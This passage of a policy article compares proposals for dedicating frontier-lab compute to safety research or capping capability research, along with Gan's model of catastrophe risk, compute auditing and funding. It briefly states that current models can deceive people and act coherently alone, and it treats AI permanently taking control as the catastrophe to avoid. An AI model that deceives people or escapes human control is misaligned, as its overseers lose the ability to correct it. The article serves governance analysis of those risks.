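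More recent proposals would also slow capability research, an approach their supporters call pacing. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support the tools that pacing would need. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper suggests requiring labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. The nonprofit calls these ideas tentative. It would start the safety minimum at about 5%, so that little harm would follow if labs misused all of it, and raise it once the rules seemed to work.

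In November, Dean and Larsen published a more detailed plan for the same organisation, built around a cap on capability research. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. Misuse classifiers and research that does little for capabilities each rise from 4% to 11%. Customers therefore get about 70% of the compute taken from capability research, and safety research gets less than 20%. The plan is mainly a way to slow labs down, and the extra safety research is a fairly small part of it.

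Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time to work on alignment. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. Today's models can do both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines legislation that would include audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. However, a lab could slow its capability research by a year and use all the freed chips to serve customers rather than to work on alignment.

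Some proposals take effect only if AI reaches a certain level. In the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks labs to promise a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd admits that this is not enough. IFP, a Washington think tank, would set risk thresholds for automated AI research. A lab that crossed one would face incentives to shift resources towards serving customers or making further automation safer.

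The numbers are easier to compare as shares of research alone:

| Proposal | Capability research | Safety research | Safety's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | no limit | at least a third of the research budget | at least 33% |
| AI Futures Project | 5% of all compute | 25% of all compute | 83% |
| Dean and Larsen, example | 20% of all compute | 11% of all compute | 35% |

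The AI Futures Project's minimum of 25% is less than a third, but its rules would give safety research five times as much compute as capability research. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute at its latest quarterly rate, according to You, so 25% would be about $10 billion a year, roughly six times what its safety research seems to use now.

### How quickly a cap wears off

A cap on a share becomes looser in absolute terms as total compute grows. If a lab's compute doubled every six months, as Anthropic's compute spending has been doing, it would not take long for a smaller share to equal the old amount:

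months to recover = doubling time × log₂(old share / new share)

For a cut from 66% to 20%, this gives 6 × log₂(3.3), or about 10 months. After that, the lab would be using more compute for capability research than it did before the cap. With a cut to 15%, it would reach that point after about 13 months.

A constant cap can delay progress by at most the same ten months, because once compute has recovered, the lab does as much research each month as it would otherwise have done ten months earlier. In Gan's model, which assumes a six-month doubling time, halving the share for capability research makes an 18-month period only 4.1 months longer, and the delay could never exceed six months.

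Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. A lasting slowdown would need a cap that keeps falling, or a limit on the amount of compute instead of the share.

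Another problem is that a lab can easily return its chips to capability research. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to a more ambitious plan, in which the US and China would pause software progress while building up huge amounts of compute. The extra compute could help with safety, but it would also make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down. A domestic cap has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If a lab kept capability research at 20% of its compute for a year while its total compute quadrupled, and then returned to 66%, it would immediately have 3.3 times as much compute for capability research as the day before, and four times as much as before the cap.

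*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper about agreements between countries, points out that safety research can continue while capability research is paused. Whether the pause helps overall depends on how much researchers learn before the lab starts again with more chips.

### Gan's model of who should pay

Giving safety research more compute leaves less for other uses. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether that compute should come from customers or from capability research.

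The model follows one lab from the point when AI can do all of the lab's coding until AI surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received in those 18 months, or about two months' worth, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year late.

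The danger at any moment depends on the lab's models, how fast they are improving, and what safety researchers have learned:

danger per month = (*h* + *k* × pace of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of having models at a given capability level for a month, and *k* is the danger of each further step up. Both depend on how capable the models already are. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves all later danger. The monthly dangers add up to a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

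The same compute produces as much safety knowledge wherever it comes from, but taking it from capability research also slows the lab down. The slowdown lowers the hazard by giving researchers more time to learn before each new capability level arrives, and raises it by keeping the lab at each dangerous level for longer. In Gan's main scenario the extra time to learn matters more, so compute taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than compute from elsewhere.

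The losses to customers are harder to compare. If customers give up chips, they lose services immediately. If capability research gives up chips, customers wait longer for better AI. They may also wait longer for chips. Under the model's assumptions, capability research is no longer necessary once AI has surpassed the experts, so its share of compute could then go to customers, and slower progress would delay this. The loss from slowing down therefore depends on how many of those chips customers could use.

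| Marginal effect of moving compute to safety | From customers | From capability research, if customers can later use all its chips | From capability research, if customers can't use any of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard removed | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Customer services lost | 39 | 66 | 37 |
| Hazard removed per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

These figures are in the model's own units, per unit of compute share. Taking compute from customers loses less than taking it from capability research if customers can later use all of the chips, and more if they can't use any. The two losses are equal when customers could use 63.5% of the lab's compute at the end.

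If the extra compute for safety comes out of customers' share and the shares stay constant, safety gets 14.8% of compute, customers keep 35.2%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls further, to 51%, if safety gets most of its extra compute early. The best schedule Gan found starts safety at more than a third of compute and returns it to 5% halfway through the growth in capability. Safety knowledge gained early reduces all later danger, and customers lose less early on because the models they go without are weaker. Allowing the regulator to cut capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point.

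Gan also starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, which falls to 14%. This cuts cumulative hazard by about 49%, from 0.29 to 0.15. The fall from 75% to 51% cuts it by about the same proportion, from 1.39 to 0.71, even though the drop in percentage points is much larger.

### What the result depends on

The model doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, which also guessed that careful regulation could reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan interprets that guess as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Safety research therefore works well in the model partly because the AI Futures Project thought that slowing down would work well. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would no longer remove more hazard than taking compute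 from customers.

The model also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. This assumption is very important, because in one variant where the danger continues, the chance of catastrophe is above 99% even under the constant split that Gan recommends for an uncertain regulator.

Whether safety research should take its compute from capability research or from customers depends on several inputs. One is how much customers value additional compute. If each additional chip is worth much less to them than the last, they lose a lot by giving up chips they already have and gain little from extra ones later, so the compute should come from capability research. Another is the share of compute that capability research already has. If that share is above 64%, a small cut causes so little delay that capability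 research is the better source, regardless of how much compute customers can use. If it is below 42%, customers are the better source even if they could never use the freed chips.

Judging by its accounts, Anthropic may be above the upper limit. According to Gan, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. That remainder includes free users and the company's internal use, however, so capability research's share could be below 64%. Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research, not from customers, who already want more than Anthropic can supply.

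Another reason to be cautious about taking compute from customers is that a real lab would probably lose revenue it needs to buy more chips. Moving from 45% to 35.2% would take away more than a fifth of customers' chips. In the model, a lab's compute grows at the same rate whatever it does, and Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out investment and revenue. Including them would make taking customers' chips cost the lab more, although a lab with less money would also build dangerous models more slowly.

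### How to verify a share

Nobody can enforce these shares without knowing how a lab uses its chips, and labs don't yet keep suitable records. Anthropic tells investors, in a passage that Gan quotes, that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, provides for independent auditors to assess how companies control their models, but it doesn't set an amount of compute for safety.

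Dean and Larsen propose that each lab keep a database of every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record who started the job, how many chip-hours it took, which code and data it used, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, convert different kinds of chip to a common unit, and estimate how many chips were idle.

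The lab would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Each disclosure would include an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random with odds proportional to the compute each used. At first, the figures could go into the safety framework that a California law, SB 53, requires. Dean and Larsen want the figures moved as soon as possible to a document that carries real legal liability, such as a company's financial statements.

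Random sampling would make large-scale mislabelling risky. Suppose a tenth of the compute labelled as outside capability research was really capability research, and a reader would recognise it from a description. The chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions exposed it would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only a fiftieth was mislabelled, the chance would be about 45% for one disclosure and higher over several.

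Labs would have good reason to relabel work, because each project counted as something else leaves more room under the cap. Some misreporting might not be dishonest, since staff who want to meet a target will tend to settle doubtful cases in the lab's favour. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method can't withstand this pressure. They argue that stronger auditing could still limit the error to about 6%, but they forecast this figure rather than measuring it in a trial.

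An error of 6% would matter much less for a cap on capability research than for a minimum share for safety. If the error is 6% of all compute, a lab that reported 20% for capability research might be using 26%, still far below 66%. But a lab that reported 11% for safety research might be using only 5%. Auditors could therefore show quite reliably that a lab had slowed down, but they would struggle to show that it had doubled its safety research.

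The AI Futures Project's minimum for safety avoids some of this difficulty by requiring publication. Auditors would only have to check whether the lab had published a project, not decide whether it was really about safety. A lab that used this compute for capability research would be funding work that its competitors could also use. But labs may avoid using their best models and code in safety experiments if they have to publish the details, which would make the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's design, but isn't sure where to draw the line.

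Compute audits would help enforce even rules that don't mention compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives the example of a rule that makes a lab wait before using a new model internally. A lab could break almost any rule of this kind on chips that nobody was monitoring, so the auditors have to account for all of the lab's chips.

### Money from outside the labs

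Charities, governments and company foundations also pay for safety research. In the 2026 count of conference papers, 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, in their acknowledgements. The next two philanthropic funders were credited in 10 and 8. Philanthropic support could therefore shrink quickly if Open Philanthropy changed its priorities.

Outside grants for safety research are small next to what labs spend on compute. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to give about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. That July, Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million (about $20 million) fund for alignment research. Together, these would have paid for about 13 hours of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026, when it was spending about $108 million a day. Both programmes may have grown since 2025.

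A fairer comparison is with Anthropic's safety research alone, which used about $400 million of compute that quarter if its July share was typical. $60 million would cover about two weeks of that compute. Spent on salaries instead, it would pay 300 researchers $200,000 each for a year. That is ten times as many people as once worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, by Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate.

OpenAI's foundation is the exception in size. In October 2025 it announced an initial commitment of $25 billion, but this covers health and curing diseases as well as making society more resilient to AI. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so it will have more to give if the company does well. It is therefore a less independent funder than a charity funded from elsewhere.

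Outside funders can pay for theory, experiments on small or openly available models, training for new researchers, and criticism that a lab wouldn't fund. This offsets some of the labs' neglect, especially of subjects that don't help them sell products.

Grants can't buy access to a lab's unreleased models or training records, so even a well-funded researcher may have to wait until customers are already using a new model. A charity also can't make a lab act on its findings. A government can require access by law, so its programmes could be more powerful than their budgets suggest. Some labs are beginning to offer access themselves. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic says they will monitor its compute figures as well as its safety practices. These evaluators will mainly check the company's work, so the arrangement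 doesn't give outside scientists the compute they would need for their own experiments.

The AI Futures Project proposes letting labs meet part of the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. One per cent of Anthropic's compute is worth about $400 million a year, far more than either of the 2025 grant programmes. Such a donation would also let outsiders choose the research questions, provided the lab gave them access to its models as well as its chips.

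### Objections to setting a number

Critics can fairly call all of these percentages arbitrary. ptd bases the 25% figure on nuclear power plants, where safety accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. But engineers know a great deal about how reactors fail, while AI researchers are still trying to find out what they need to guard against. Gan calculates the 14.8% figure, but it follows directly from the decision to let customers lose 11.5% of their services. If customers could lose three times as much, the same calculation would give safety about 31% of compute and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 41%.

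An arbitrary number can still be useful. Nobody has shown that 25% is better than 20%, but someone who thinks 6% is far too low could accept either, and regulators could adjust it later. The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to limit the risk of catastrophe directly, for example to about 1% a month for each company. This is closer to what people care about, but it requires assessors to estimate the risk, and companies will press them to say it is low. A 1% limit is also high. If three companies each ran that risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months.

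A quota could also produce a lot of poor research. If a rule counts chips, a lab can comply by running its safety experiments at a needlessly large scale, and a researcher who finds a method that needs less compute makes the quota harder to meet. Publication would let outsiders see the waste but wouldn't prevent it. This is a strong objection to suddenly introducing a high minimum, and a good reason to begin near 5%. It hardly applies to a cap on capability research, since a lab could meet the cap without doing any safety research.

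Safety research may also be unable to grow fast enough to use the money well. If a lab raised safety's share from 5% to 25% in a year while its total compute quadrupled, its safety teams would have 20 times as much compute. No lab could hire and train good researchers nearly that fast. Gan's model allows for some of this waste by assuming that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest grows with the square root of safety's share. Under those assumptions, raising the share from 5% to 25% speeds up learning by only 62%.

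A lab could use some of the extra compute to run AI agents, which already work on safety projects with a clear score, and to monitor its own models better. It would still be short of people who can decide which questions matter. It could reasonably increase safety's share in steps, and give money and compute to outside researchers in the meantime.

### Competition law and rivals

Competition law generally stops rival companies from agreeing to limit what they produce. An agreement among labs to do less capability research could look like an agreement to offer customers worse products, even if the motive was safety. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A lab can still decide on its own what share to give safety research, and a legal minimum wouldn't require an agreement among the labs.

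A legal minimum would also partly address the question Karpf (2026) raises in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race. A slowdown that the leading companies design for themselves might protect their lead as well as the public.

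A common rule would also help with the labs' reluctance to go first. Fortune (2026) reports that they want neutral rules that the government verifies and applies to everyone at once. In research that UChicago Harris describes, each company devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more companies join the race. This suggests that a voluntary share would be hardest to maintain, and a common minimum most useful, in a crowded market.

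Taking compute from customers avoids part of the problem. In Gan's model, this doesn't delay any new capability, so a lab could do it alone without falling behind in research. It would lose sales to rivals, though, and might fall behind later because it had less money for chips. The model represents rivals only as a deadline. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), another companion paper, extends the model to competing labs.

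American rules wouldn't bind Chinese labs. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because Chinese labs learn so much from American models and methods. If American labs only slowed down, Chinese labs would still have less to copy. The US could also speed up again if China got close to overtaking it, and could use the time to protect its models from theft. But under the assumptions used earlier, cutting capability research from 66% to 20% could eventually put American labs about ten months behind where they would have been, which is most of the year China would need to catch up.
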